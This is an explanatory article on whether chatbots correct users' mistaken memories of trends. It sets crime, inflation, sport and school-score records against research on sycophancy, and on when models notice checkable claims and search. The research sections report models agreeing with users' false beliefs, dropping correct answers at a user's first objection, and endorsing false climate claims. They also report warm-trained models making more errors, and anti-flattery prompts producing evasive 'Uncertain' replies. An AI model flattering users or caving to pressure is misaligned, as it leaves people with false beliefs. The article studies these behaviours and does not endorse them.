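| Murder | 5.7 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Robbery | 150.1 | 101.1 | 71.2 | 67.4 | 49.4 |
| Aggravated assault | 291.7 | 229.3 | 271.3 | 267.4 | 238.0 |
| Burglary | 731.7 | 536.3 | 306.0 | 253.2 | 193.6 |
| Car theft | 399.4 | 215.0 | 243.8 | 321.9 | 197.0 |

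Robbery and burglary fell from each year in the table to the next, so anyone who remembers less of either in an earlier one of those years is mistaken. But the murder rate rose by half between 2014 and 2020, and car theft rose by half between 2014 and 2023. Anyone who complained about either at the time was describing a real increase. The same complaint is now out of date, and a chatbot could usefully say so. Aggravated assault was still slightly more common in 2025 than in 2014.

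The survey also shows some recent rises. Between 2020 and 2024, the rate of violence by strangers rose from 7.1 to 10.8 per 1,000 people, and the rate of violence with a weapon rose from 3.4 to 5.4. The starting year affects the size of these rises, because the survey's rate of serious violence was unusually low in 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

A change in definition can also create an apparent trend. The FBI's rate for rape rose from 26.9 per 100,000 in 2012 to 36.5 in 2013, when the bureau adopted a broader definition. The rate in 2025 was 36.1. A chatbot that compared 2012 with 2025 and missed the footnote about the change would report a rise of about a third, much of which may come from the new definition.

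### When the two records disagree

The survey and police figures are hardest to reconcile in 2022. The survey's rate of serious violence rose 75%, from 5.6 per 1,000 in 2021 to 9.8, while the police rate rose from 3.8 to 4.0.

Unreported crime doesn't fully explain the difference between the survey and the police records. The survey also asks victims whether the police knew about the incident, and the rate of serious violence that victims said the police knew about rose from 2.9 to 4.7. If all those incidents had been recorded, the police rate should have risen steeply too. Sampling error probably doesn't fully explain the difference either, because the margins of error for the two years don't overlap.

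The police figures for 2021 may be part of the problem. The FBI received too little data while it was switching to its more detailed reporting system, and it warns against comparing that year with others. But starting from 2020 makes little difference, because the survey rate was 5.6 that year and the police rate 3.8, the same as in 2021. The survey and the police figures also cover different populations, and police may not record every complaint as the crime the victim describes. None of this seems to explain a gap that large.

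In 2022, a record 56% of Gallup's respondents said crime had risen in their area. Many of them were exaggerating according to the police figures, but they may well have been right according to the victimization survey. A chatbot that consulted only the FBI figures would have corrected them with more confidence than the evidence allowed.

The two records also differ for the decade from 2015 to 2024, when serious violence rose by about 30% in the survey but hardly changed in the police record. Both show it falling in 2025. The survey rate fell by 25%, and Asher (2026) notes in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* that the survey's falls were larger than the FBI's for every type of crime. Total violence in the survey didn't change significantly, though. Most of it is simple assault, such as a shove or a punch that causes no serious injury, and the simple assault rate barely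 changed.

The newest survey figures are easy to misread because the bureau introduced a redesigned questionnaire that picks up much more crime than the old one. The bureau ran both versions in 2024.

| Property crimes per 1,000 households | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Old questionnaire | 97.6 | not used |
| New questionnaire | 138.0 | 111.2 |

A chatbot that took the 2024 figure from Remrey and Tinney's brief and the 2025 figure from Truman and Tapp's would conclude that property crime had risen by 14%, when it actually fell by 19%. Both figures are official and both documents came out in 2026, so a user who clicked on the links would find the numbers the chatbot had quoted. Truman and Tapp warn that the old and new estimates aren't comparable, but a chatbot could take the 2025 figure without reading the warning.

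### Prices

People who remember lower prices are usually right, because most prices rise in most years. A chatbot should therefore confirm such memories far more often than it corrects them.

People can mistake high prices for fast-rising prices. The standard record of consumer prices in the United States is the Consumer Price Index, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes every month. It tracks the cost of a large basket of goods and services, with the average for 1982 to 1984 set at 100.

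| June | Index | Increase over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 256.1 | 1.6% |
| 2020 | 257.8 | 0.6% |
| 2021 | 271.7 | 5.4% |
| 2022 | 296.3 | 9.1% |
| 2023 | 305.1 | 3.0% |
| 2024 | 314.2 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 322.6 | 2.7% |

Inflation, the rate at which prices rise, fell by two thirds between June 2022 and June 2023, but prices still rose 3% over that year. By June 2025 they were 26% higher than six years earlier. A shopper who said then that prices were much higher than before the pandemic and an economist who said that inflation had come down were both right.

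A chatbot that answers the shopper with the economist's figure corrects a claim the shopper didn't make. The chatbot would be right to object only if the shopper had said that prices were rising faster than in 2022.

Longer memories of rising prices are also correct. The index averaged about 108 in 1985, so by 2025 the basket cost roughly three times as much. "Food used to cost nothing" is an exaggeration, but food prices have risen. Whether food has become harder to afford also depends on wages. Some prices have fallen. A television costs far less now than it did in the 1990s, even before adjusting for size and quality.

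People are less reliable about how fast prices are rising. The official index weights each item by its share of household spending, so rent counts for much more than milk, but shoppers seem to weigh prices differently. D'Acunto, Malmendier and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to Grocery Prices and Inflation Expectations*, matched people's inflation expectations with records of their purchases. The prices of frequently bought items influenced expectations more than the prices of items that took up more of the budget, and price rises influenced them more than cuts of a similar size.

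Suppose a household spends 10% of its money on groceries, which have gone up by 10%, and the rest on things that have gone up by 2%. The official method gives an inflation rate of 2.8%. But if groceries account for 60% of the times its members pay for something, and they judge inflation by those occasions, it will feel like 6.8%. They may remember every price accurately and still overestimate inflation, because they weight price rises by how often they pay rather than how much they spend.

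Expectations can distort the comparison even when people can see both prices. Many Germans believed that the introduction of euro notes and coins in 2002 had pushed prices up sharply, although official inflation that year was below 2%. In *Expectancy confirmation in spite of disconfirming evidence*, Traut-Mattausch, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2004) gave people restaurant menus with the old prices in marks and the new ones in euros. People tended to see an increase when prices had stayed the same overall, and little change when prices had fallen.

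That experiment involved an unfamiliar currency and a widely reported belief, so the bias may be smaller in ordinary times. The study by D'Acunto and colleagues is more about expected inflation than remembered prices. Still, the two are fairly consistent. People tend to be right that prices have gone up but to overestimate how quickly. The official figure is also an average, so a household that spends an unusually large share of its income on food or fuel may have faced higher inflation than the index shows.

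### Sport

Claims about sport mix measured quantities, such as times, distances, goals and the length of games, with qualities that are mostly a matter of judgment, such as skill, toughness and entertainment.

Athletes' measured performances have often improved. The men's 100 metres world record fell from 9.95 seconds in 1968 to 9.58 in 2009. Better tracks and shoes may have helped, and the faster time isn't evidence that the 2009 record holder had more talent than his predecessors.

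The claim that "football was better in the nineties" is harder to test. One relevant measure is goals per match in the Premier League, England's top division, which was 2.65 in the first season, 1992–93, and 3.28 in 2023–24. A fan who says there used to be more goals is wrong about those two seasons, but one who says the football used to be better may not care about goals and may think that modern defending has got worse.

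The complaint that baseball games drag on was correct for decades but is now out of date. A nine-inning game in the American major leagues took about 2 hours 35 minutes on average in the mid-1980s and about 3 hours 10 minutes in 2021. In 2023 the leagues introduced a clock that limits the time between pitches, and the average fell to about 2 hours 40 minutes.

The best evidence on judgements of quality is the Dutch study in which people favoured footballers from their own adolescence. Fans of different ages can't all have grown up during the sport's best years, but one generation might have. The study gives a chatbot a reason to doubt a fan's memory as evidence of decline, but it doesn't show that football is as good as ever.

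Some judgements can be partly measured. A fan who says that players used to be tougher might mean that they missed fewer matches through injury, or that referees let more fouls go. There may be figures for both, but they would test only these narrower claims, and the fan could reasonably reply that toughness means something else.

### Declines that are real

Some declines that people perceive are real, such as the recent fall in American school test scores. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal programme, tests samples of pupils in the same subjects every few years. In eighth grade, when pupils are about 13 or 14, the average reading score fell from 268 in 2013 to 258 in 2024, and the average mathematics score fell from 285 to 274. Reading scores fell both before and during the pandemic.

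Whether scores have fallen depends on the starting year. The average eighth-grade mathematics score was 263 in 1990, so a parent who was in eighth grade that year would be wrong to say that today's pupils do worse at maths than their own class did, though an older sibling who took the test in 2013 would be right. In reading, the 2024 average was close to the 1992 average of 260, so almost all the gains made since 1992 had been lost.

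*Decline of the North American avifauna* (Rosenberg, Dokter and colleagues, 2019) estimated that the United States and Canada had lost nearly 3 billion wild birds since 1970, or 29% of the total. Someone who remembers seeing more birds in the garden as a child is relying on a very small sample, but the wider record supports that memory.

Some trends have worsened even though crime has fallen overall. Reported assaults on police officers rose from 9.3 per 100 officers in 2016 to 13.8 in 2025, the highest rate in the ten years of data the FBI shows. According to Asher, the share of murders that police departments claimed to have solved fell from 92% in the early 1960s to around 60% in most recent years.

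The records show a long decline in the share of crimes that police solve, but its true size is uncertain because departments in the 1960s may have overstated how many they solved. Asher considers the robbery clearance rates from that decade unreliable, and mentions that the criminologist Philip Cook thinks the fall for murder might be a good thing. More recently, the share of murders solved has risen, and in 2025 it was the highest in decades.

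### Sorting the claims

The table below sorts the section's examples by what the figures support. The claims are about the United States unless they name somewhere else.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Crime went up in 2025" | False | Police rates of violent and property crime fell steeply, and the survey also found less serious violence and property crime |
| "There are more murders per head than in the 1980s" | False | The 2025 rate was the lowest since at least 1960 |
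| "In mid-2025 prices were rising faster than in 2022" | False | Annual inflation was 2.7% in June 2025 and 9.1% in June 2022 |
| "There were more goals in the Premier League's first season than in 2023–24" (per match) | False | The average was 2.65 in 1992–93 and 3.28 in 2023–24 |
| "Things cost less when I was young" | True | The basket cost about three times as much in 2025 as in 1985 |
| "Eighth graders read less well than in 2013" | True | The average score had fallen by 10 points by 2024 |
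| "There used to be more birds" | True | North America has lost about 29% of them since 1970 |
| "People attack police officers more often than in 2016" | True | The reported rate rose from 9.3 to 13.8 per 100 officers |
| "Violent crime is worse than when I was a child" | True only for some periods | The police rate was lower before 1968, and higher in the decades that most adults remember |
| "Car theft has got worse" | True only for some periods | It rose by half from 2014 to 2023, then fell below its 2014 rate |
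| "Children are worse at maths than we were" | True only for some periods | Eighth-grade scores are lower than in 2013 and higher than in 1990 |
| "Baseball games keep getting longer" | True only for some periods | They did until 2021, and became much shorter in 2023 |
| "Serious violence rose between 2015 and 2024" | Not decidable by data | The survey shows a rise of about 30% and the police record almost none |
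| "Football was better in the nineties" | Not decidable by data | Goals can be counted, but fans disagree about what makes football good |
| "Players used to be tougher" | Not decidable by data | Injury or foul figures would test only one meaning of "tougher" |

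## How often chatbots agree with a mistaken belief when they look nothing up

A user who writes "There are more murders per head now than in the 1980s" is wrong about the United States, and a large chatbot has probably learned enough in training to say so. If it doesn't search, its reply depends on its training and on how much the user's remark influences it. Researchers usually measure this influence by asking each question twice, once neutrally and once with a wrong belief attached, and counting the answers that change.

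### The paired-prompt test

Chatbots' answers vary somewhat from one run to the next, so a single changed answer is weak evidence, and researchers need many questions or many repeats.

Studies differ in what they count. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small models multiple-choice exam questions along with a user's opinion that was always wrong, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models picked the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. These figures include questions the models would have got wrong anyway, and all seven models date from 2024 or earlier. Measuring how often a user's belief turns a right answer into a wrong one requires comparing each model's answers to the same question with and without the user's opinion in the prompt.

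### Three Chinese models

In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite on 12,165 yes/no questions derived from real Chinese web searches. They instructed each model to use only its own knowledge, not to search the web, and to reply only "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain".

Each question came in five versions. One was neutral, one added that the user thought the answer was yes, and one added that the user thought it was no. The other two each stated one of these beliefs and told the model not to go along with the user. Every model answered all five versions with reasoning off and with reasoning on (working through the problem in writing before answering). Nine of the 364,950 responses went missing, leaving 364,941.

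Liu and colleagues marked each answer correct (C), incorrect (I) or uncertain (U), and calculated transition rates between the neutral version and the version with a wrong belief. The rate from correct to incorrect is

T(C→I) = (questions answered correctly at first and incorrectly with the belief) / (questions answered correctly at first)

The rates from correct to uncertain and from uncertain to incorrect are also each calculated as a share of their starting group. Because these were yes/no questions, an incorrect answer was always the one the user had suggested.

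DeepSeek with reasoning off had the highest rates of abandoning correct answers. When the user expressed a wrong belief, it changed 12.1% of its correct answers to incorrect ones and another 18.4% to "Uncertain". Qwen with reasoning on had the highest rate for any type of change, adopting the user's wrong answer on 56.1% of the questions where it had been uncertain. Doubao with reasoning on did so on 39.8% of such questions.

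DeepSeek's 12.1% covers slightly more answers than Qwen's 56.1% because the two percentages have different denominators. Qwen with reasoning on was uncertain about only 9.5% of the neutral questions, and 56.1% of those is about 5% of all questions. DeepSeek with reasoning off was right about 51.5% of the neutral questions, and 12.1% of those is about 6% of all questions.

Reasoning didn't reliably stop the models from adopting the user's mistake. It made all three less likely to switch from a correct answer to uncertainty, but more likely to switch from uncertainty to the user's mistake. It also made Qwen switch from correct to incorrect answers more often, and the other two less often. Perhaps reasoning makes a model more likely to settle on a definite answer, and the user's opinion sways that answer when the model has little else to go on.

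Because Liu and colleagues also tested correct beliefs, their figures give both a false agreement rate and a false correction rate.

| Model | Reasoning | Wrong on the neutral question | False agreement rate | False correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Off | 20.6% | 26.8% | 21.2% |
| Qwen | On | 29.3% | 41.4% | 25.7% |
| DeepSeek | Off | 21.0% | 22.1% | 22.6% |
| DeepSeek | On | 19.9% | 26.9% | 18.5% |
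| Doubao | Off | 12.5% | 21.6% | 15.5% |
| Doubao | On | 21.1% | 31.1% | 21.8% |

Most of the false agreement came from errors the models made anyway, not from flattery. They got many of the questions wrong when asked neutrally, and stating the user's mistaken belief raised the error rate by 1 to 12 percentage points. When users were right, the models contradicted them about a fifth of the time.

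The direction of the mistake also mattered. With reasoning off, all three models gave fewer correct answers when the truth was yes and the user said no, by 4.3 to 9.2 points. When the truth was no and the user said yes, they gave more correct answers than before, by 4.5 to 9.9 points. Simple flattery can't explain that increase, but the added sentence may have made the models more likely to answer "No" whatever the user believed. People who wrongly remember a decline usually make an affirmative claim ("crime has gone up"), so their mistake resembles the case where the models did better. But the models also gave fewer "Uncertain" answers overall, so correct and wrong answers could both have increased.

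These questions were fairly hard for the models, which got only 44 to 63% of the neutral ones right. Chatbots may do better on familiar facts. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models resisted wrong suggestions better on questions they usually answered correctly. On that basis, a chatbot should resist a mistaken belief about the national murder rate better than one about burglaries in one town. However, the same paper cites a case in which GPT-4 switched its answer even after stating 98.9% confidence.

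### Why telling a model not to flatter can make it vaguer

Liu and colleagues told models not to agree unless the user was right. This instruction reduced agreement with false beliefs in most settings, but it did much less for accuracy.

The problem is clearest in Doubao with reasoning off. When the user held a wrong belief, the instruction cut Doubao's incorrect answers from 21.6% to 12.3%, but it also cut correct answers from 42.1% to 37.8% and raised "Uncertain" answers from 36.3% to 50.0%. DeepSeek with reasoning off showed a similar pattern, as about a fifth of the answers it had got right despite the user's wrong belief became uncertain when the instruction was added.

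The anti-flattery instruction contains no information about the question. If a model relies on the user's opinion because it doesn't know the answer, telling it not to do so doesn't help it find the answer, and "Uncertain" is the only reply that neither flatters the user nor risks a mistake. The instruction can also move a model away from correct answers it wasn't confident in. Some of the extra uncertainty may arise because the anti-flattery prompt specified when to answer "Uncertain", for instance when reliable information was lacking, and the other prompts didn't. The experiment can't separate the effect of that definition from that of the warning against flattery.

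Qwen with reasoning on became less swayed by the user's opinion, right or wrong, but its overall accuracy barely changed. Its correct answers rose from 56.1% to 63.3% when the user's belief was wrong and fell from 71.0% to 64.4% when it was right, so the average went from 63.6% to 63.9%. For DeepSeek and Doubao, the same average fell by 2 to 7 points, depending on the model and setting.

In a conversation about crime, the extra uncertainty might lead a chatbot to say, "It's hard to say, crime statistics are complicated." The user would not learn whether they had remembered the trend correctly. If the chatbot can search, admitting uncertainty could at least prompt it to do so.

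### Phrasing and tone

People usually state a belief less formally than "I think the answer is Yes". They say "Football was better in the nineties, right?" or "Maybe it's just me, but food used to be cheaper." In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) tested how such wording affects the answers of 106 models, using 20 personal decisions with no correct answer, such as what to name a cat. Models had to answer yes or no to prompts such as "Is Luna the better choice?", "Luna is the better choice, right?" and "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" Parikh tested both options in every decision so that a model's tendency to favour one of them would cancel out.

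On average, the models answered yes to 48% of the neutral questions, 41% of those ending in "right?" and 68% of those ending in "maybe?". The tentative "maybe?" drew more agreement than the confident "right?" in 103 of the 106 models, and the gap appeared in nearly every model when Parikh reworded the questions in two other ways.

Older models tended to agree more when the user added "right?" than when the question was neutral, while the newest models in five of six families agreed less. This apparent improvement may be narrow. When the user said "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average. It rose in 105 of the 106 models, including those whose agreement fell most with "right?". A user who has settled on a name reveals at least as strong a preference as one who adds "right?", so the newer models seem to react to the form of the question rather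 than to the user's preference.

The size of the effect also depends on the neutral question used for comparison. When that question was "Should I go with Luna?", the models answered yes 71% of the time, and adding a confident tag lowered agreement by 17 points on average. When the question listed both names, the drop was 1.4 points. A study that used only the first wording could reach quite a different conclusion about how well models resist pressure from one that used only the second.

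These results measure how readily a model says yes, which is only part of what happens when someone misremembers a crime rate. They don't show factual sycophancy, since no answer about a cat's name is false. The test also can't distinguish disagreement from refusal. In a sample of longer replies, a reader judged that 24 of the 47 that opened with "no" were refusals or a form of "it depends".

Wang and colleagues found that their small models agreed more when users stated a belief as their own ("I believe") than when they attributed it to others ("They believe"). Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor made little difference, changing any model's agreement by at most 4.4 points.

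Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested the effect of the chatbot's own tone in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They further trained five models from 2024 on conversations in which the replies had the same content but a friendlier, more caring style. They then asked the warm and original versions factual and medical questions, sometimes adding a false belief, an expression of emotion, or both.

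| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 6.8 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness nearly doubled the gap between warm and original models, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. A false belief combined with emotion widened the gap by only about one point more than a false belief alone, so the belief seems to matter more than the emotion.

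The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception among the smallest. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, errors mostly stayed level or fell, so further training in itself wasn't the problem. Instructing a model to be warm also increased errors, though less consistently. The models are now old, and commercial developers may balance warmth and accuracy better than this experiment did, but people do use chatbots deliberately made friendly.

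### Why nostalgia may invite agreement

The remark "I really miss how safe it felt when I was little. Crime is so much worse now" is sad, uses the first person, and states a belief flatly. In separate experiments, first-person beliefs and settled preferences drew more agreement, and sadness led warm models to make more mistakes. A chatbot therefore seems likely to agree with a nostalgic remark more often than with the same claim stated neutrally.

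That is an inference, and it may be wrong. None of these experiments combined all three features, and the features' effects may not add up. Parikh's questions had no right answers, and the sadness result comes from models that researchers had trained to be warm. Nostalgia is also often more pleasant than sad. And a user who reminisces may not ask anything, so a chatbot could sympathise with the feeling without addressing the claim about crime.

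If the result for "maybe?" carries over to facts, chatbots might be less likely to correct a user who says "Maybe I'm imagining it, but weren't people safer then?" than one who is sure, even though the hesitant user is probably more open to correction.

### When the user objects

A chatbot can correct a mistaken belief at first and still end up agreeing with it. A user who is told that crime has fallen may reply "No, I lived through it", and the chatbot then has to defend its answer or drop it.

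In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a large test of whether chatbots agree with mistaken beliefs about climate. The best models got 88 to 96% of textbook-style questions right, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by citing made-up evidence. Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under this pressure.

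About eight in ten of the correct answers that changed did so at the user's first objection, before the user had offered any reason. If roughly a third of all correct answers changed, then about a quarter of all correct answers changed at that first objection.

Press accounts differ on how far the models went. Heath (2026) writes in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that every model ended up confirming false statements. Global Issues says more cautiously that every model gave way and that some endorsed false claims, such as that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change. The difference is important because a chatbot can back off from a fact without asserting the opposite.

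The models were worse at weighing evidence than at recalling facts. Even the best were right only 71 to 77% of the time when asked whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a scientific claim. That could matter for remembered trends, because users often argue from an anecdote, such as a neighbour's burglary, and the chatbot has to judge how relevant it is to a national trend. Even before a user argued, the models averaged 88.6% accuracy in English and 78.3% in Swahili, so a Swahili speaker is more likely to get a wrong answer at the outset.

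A few weeks later, Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, tried the same three kinds of pressure on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations about three false climate claims. None of the chatbots changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini opened every reply by saying the claim was still false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped saying so in five of its nine conversations, in four of them after the user claimed to be a climate scientist.

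This test is tiny, but chance alone is unlikely to explain its different result at the first objection. If a quarter of answers gave way at that point, as the rough calculation above suggests, the odds of seeing none in 27 independent conversations would be about 1 in 2,400. The true odds are less extreme because three claims repeated several times aren't really 27 independent trials. The three claims may have been easy, or these three chatbots may be less likely to give way than the typical model in the UNESCO test. As Illingworth points out, the report gives no results by model for that experiment, so the second possibility can't be checked.

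ChatGPT's response to the supposed scientist also contrasts with Wang and colleagues' finding that claimed expertise barely mattered. The models they tested were much smaller and may not have made use of the credentials users claimed. Newer models may be more responsive to such claims, which is sensible when the user is an expert and harmful when they aren't. "I was a police officer for thirty years" might therefore be more persuasive than "I remember", even though neither establishes a national trend.

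### Training on approval

Chatbots are sycophantic partly because developers train them to give replies that people like. After a model learns to predict text, raters compare pairs of its replies and choose the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict those choices as a score, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that score well. If raters sometimes prefer a pleasant wrong answer to an unwelcome right one, the chatbot learns that preference too. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis in which Sharma and colleagues found a bias towards agreement in the data developers use for this training.

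A small bias can be enough. In the standard mathematical model of this process, if a share *p* of raters prefer the agreeing reply to the correcting one, the gap between the two replies' scores is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The developer also sets a penalty, β, that keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour. At the theoretical optimum, training multiplies the chatbot's original odds of agreeing by (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/β).

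A fairly small change in what raters reward could greatly change how often a chatbot agrees with false claims. Suppose 60% of raters prefer to be agreed with and β is 0.1. The multiplier is then 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and a chatbot that originally agreed with 5% of false claims would now agree with about 75%. If 60% of raters preferred the correction instead, the same formula implies that training would nearly eliminate the agreement. These numbers are invented, and real training stops well short of this optimum.

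Parikh has some evidence from four models whose developers publish a version after each stage of training. Before the stages that turn a text predictor into a chatbot, none of the four agreed noticeably more with "maybe?" than with "right?". Afterwards all four did, by 10 to 28 points. In one of them, OLMo 3.1 32B, saying "I've settled on it" raised agreement by 19 points before the stage where the model learns directly from pairs of better and worse replies, and by 42 points after it. The preferences in such data don't always come from people, so this is evidence about training on preferences and only indirectly about human approval.

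Approval training can't be the whole explanation. Two of the models Wang and colleagues tested, Pythia and OPT, were trained only to predict text, yet they chose the user's wrong option at least 46.6% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random among four options. This fits a view Shapira and colleagues explore, that sycophancy is partly a tendency to give too much weight to whatever is in the prompt. Ibrahim and colleagues also got models to agree with false beliefs more often by changing only the style of the training replies, without asking anyone to rate them.

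Developers can train against the problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after widespread complaints that it flattered users, and later described a training change aimed at sycophancy. Such training might explain the newer models' resistance to "right?", but Parikh could not establish the cause, and newer models differ from older ones in many other ways.

### Differences between current models

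Agreement still varies widely between models. These are the approximate rates at which five fairly recent models said yes in Parikh's cat-name format.

| Model | Neutral question | "..., right?" | "..., maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 18% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61% | 42% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | 35% | 32% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46% | 50% | 79% |
| Mistral Small (2603) | 84% | 96% | 97% |

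Mistral Small agrees with nearly every mistaken belief. Claude Fable 5.1 is the most sensitive of the five to wording, and is more than three times as likely to agree when the user ends with "maybe?" as when the user ends with "right?". It agrees less often than Grok 4.7 with "right?" but slightly more often with "maybe?", so a ranking by agreement would change with the wording.

A single figure for how often chatbots agree with a mistaken belief would be misleading. Models from the same company can differ as much as models from rival companies, as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did in Shapira and colleagues' test. The same model can also behave differently with reasoning on or off, and a free version may not match a paid one.

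Users can get a rough idea of how their own chatbot behaves by switching off web search and running the paired test. They could ask in one conversation whether burglary in the United States has become more common since 2006, then ask again in a new one, adding that they remember far less of it back then. They could also ask about a decline that really happened, such as the fall in eighth-grade reading scores since 2013, to see whether the chatbot confirms it.

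## How a chatbot notices a checkable claim and decides to look it up

A user might tell a chatbot, "I really miss how safe it felt when I was little. Crime is so much worse now." Even with web search, the chatbot can reply with only sympathy. To look up the figures, it first has to recognise that the second sentence contains a factual claim, then judge that what it learned in training isn't enough to settle it.

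When a chatbot doesn't search, the user can't see whether it missed the claim or noticed it and decided not to look it up. One way to find out is to also pose the claim as a plain question. If the chatbot searches when someone asks "Has crime risen in the United States since the 1980s?" but not when someone makes the same claim while reminiscing, it probably missed the claim in the reminiscence. If it searches in neither case, it probably treated its own knowledge as sufficient.

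Small failure rates at each step also compound. A chatbot that recognises 80% of checkable claims and searches for 80% of those will look up only 64% of the total.

### Recognising nostalgia

The closest evidence on whether models notice checkable claims comes from news articles. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) tested whether models can find passages likely to trigger one of nine cognitive biases in readers, including declinism. A passage counts as declinist if it compares the present with an idealised past and leaves out that past's problems. A plain report that something has got worse doesn't count. The annotators' guide gives "There was a time when this country worked" as an invented example of declinism. Its invented example of aplain report says that a region's manufacturing employment fell from 38% in 1970 to 11% in 2023 while service employment rose.

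Two trained annotators marked up 50 English articles, and Fettach settled the final labels. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, then had to name the biases in each article and copy out the passages that contained them. Fettach and De Bie scored them with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses real cases or flags false ones. With ten annotated articles in the prompt as examples, the models averaged 0.55 for detecting which articles contained declinism but only 0.06 for locating the passages, a task on which Claude Opus 4.8 scored zero.

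On average, the models reported declinism in 10.5 articles, but only six contained any. Combined with the F1 score, this implies that a typical model caught four or five of the six and wrongly flagged about six others. Many of the mistakes involved passages that merely mentioned the past. Of the passages that the models called declinist but no annotator had marked for any bias, 35% contained a year or a phrase such as "used to" or "no longer", compared with 11% of random passages of the same length.

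The models had less guidance than the annotators. The models' one-line definition of declinism left out the condition about omitting the past's problems, and Fettach and De Bie didn't switch on any reasoning mode. Six articles are also too few for a precise score. But the annotators agreed more closely on declinist passages than on passages showing any other bias, so the declinist ones can't have been especially hard to pick out.

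In *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News*, Mahmoud, Solopova and colleagues (2026) studied eight ways writers use time to persuade. One is nostalgia, which they define as invoking a cherished past, as in "We must return to the prosperity of the postwar years." Human annotators labelled the sentences of 458 English and German articles. Models then labelled a test set of 3,517 sentences, seeing each one on its own.

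| Model | F1 for nostalgia | F1 for contrasts between past and present |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training on the task | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training on the task | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Training on other articles from the collection helped with most of the eight categories but not with nostalgia, probably because it was too rare to learn from. Nostalgia also has few telltale words. Urgent sentences tend to contain words like "must" and "soon", but the words most typical of nostalgic sentences were "you" and "have", which Mahmoud and colleagues attribute to obituaries and tributes. The annotators found nostalgia difficult too, and in English they agreed less about it than about any other category.

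The contrast category is closer to a remembered trend. One of its examples is "Twenty years ago tuition was manageable, today it traps students in debt." Models did somewhat better on these sentences but still made many mistakes.

### Nostalgia and checkable claims

A chatbot needs to spot a claim that figures can test, but it doesn't need to recognise nostalgia. Many nostalgic sentences contain no testable claim. In the guide used by Fettach and De Bie, the declinist example is almost impossible to check, while the sentence about manufacturing jobs would be easy. Mahmoud and colleagues give no label to their example "Inflation rose by 2% in 2024" because it states a fact without trying to persuade anyone.

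An opinion article about crime in the collection shows the same mismatch. The annotators gave "Shoplifting was not a way of life before lockdowns" three labels, including nostalgia, and marked "Crime is up" as a contrast between past and present. But the most checkable statement, a quoted report that the urban violent crime rate rose by 40% between 2019 and 2023, has no label because the annotators left out quotations. That figure comes from the National Crime Victimization Survey, so even a nostalgic article can cite real data.

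Low scores for nostalgia are only weak evidence that chatbots miss claims like "Crime is so much worse now", because a blunt statement in a two-sentence message is probably easier to spot than a passage in a 750-word article. Chatbots may be more likely to miss claims that a user only implies. For example, "You could leave your door unlocked back then" suggests that burglary used to be rarer, but it doesn't mention burglary or the present.

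### When models choose to search

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested how models decide whether to search, using 400 multiple-choice questions. Half covered widely known facts, such as which international agreement regulates the trade in conventional arms. The rest came from news articles dated 17 and 18 November 2025, which were probably too recent for the models to have seen in training. One was about which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on 18 November. Every question included "Not enough information to answer" as an option.

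Five commercial models answered the questions, each with the option of using its developer's own search tool. The table leaves out Gemini 2.5 Flash because a fault in the test software recorded a search for every reply. The figures for Claude 3.5 Haiku are uncertain because nobody verified how the software detected its searches.

| Model | Searched on well-known facts | Searched on news questions | News questions with a time cue | News questions without one |
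|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 92% | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 90% | 99% | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11% | 64% | 62% | 66% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 20% | 34% | 2% |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast were good at choosing when to search. Each searched on only 2 of the 200 questions about well-known facts. On the news questions, both got 83% right when they could search, compared with 37% for GPT-5 mini and 24% for Grok 4 Fast when they couldn't.

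Models that admit uncertainty don't always search. Mistral Small rarely searched, although it was right on 38 of the 39 news questions where it did. On another 90, it chose "Not enough information" without searching, even though a search could have supplied the information.

Part of the good performance came from the wording of the questions. Pathirage and Srijomkwan counted a question as having a time cue if it contained a recent year or a word such as "recent", "latest" or "today". More than half of the news questions had a cue, but only one question about well-known facts did. The two better models searched less often on news questions without a cue, but still far more often than on questions about well-known facts, so they weren't responding to those words alone.

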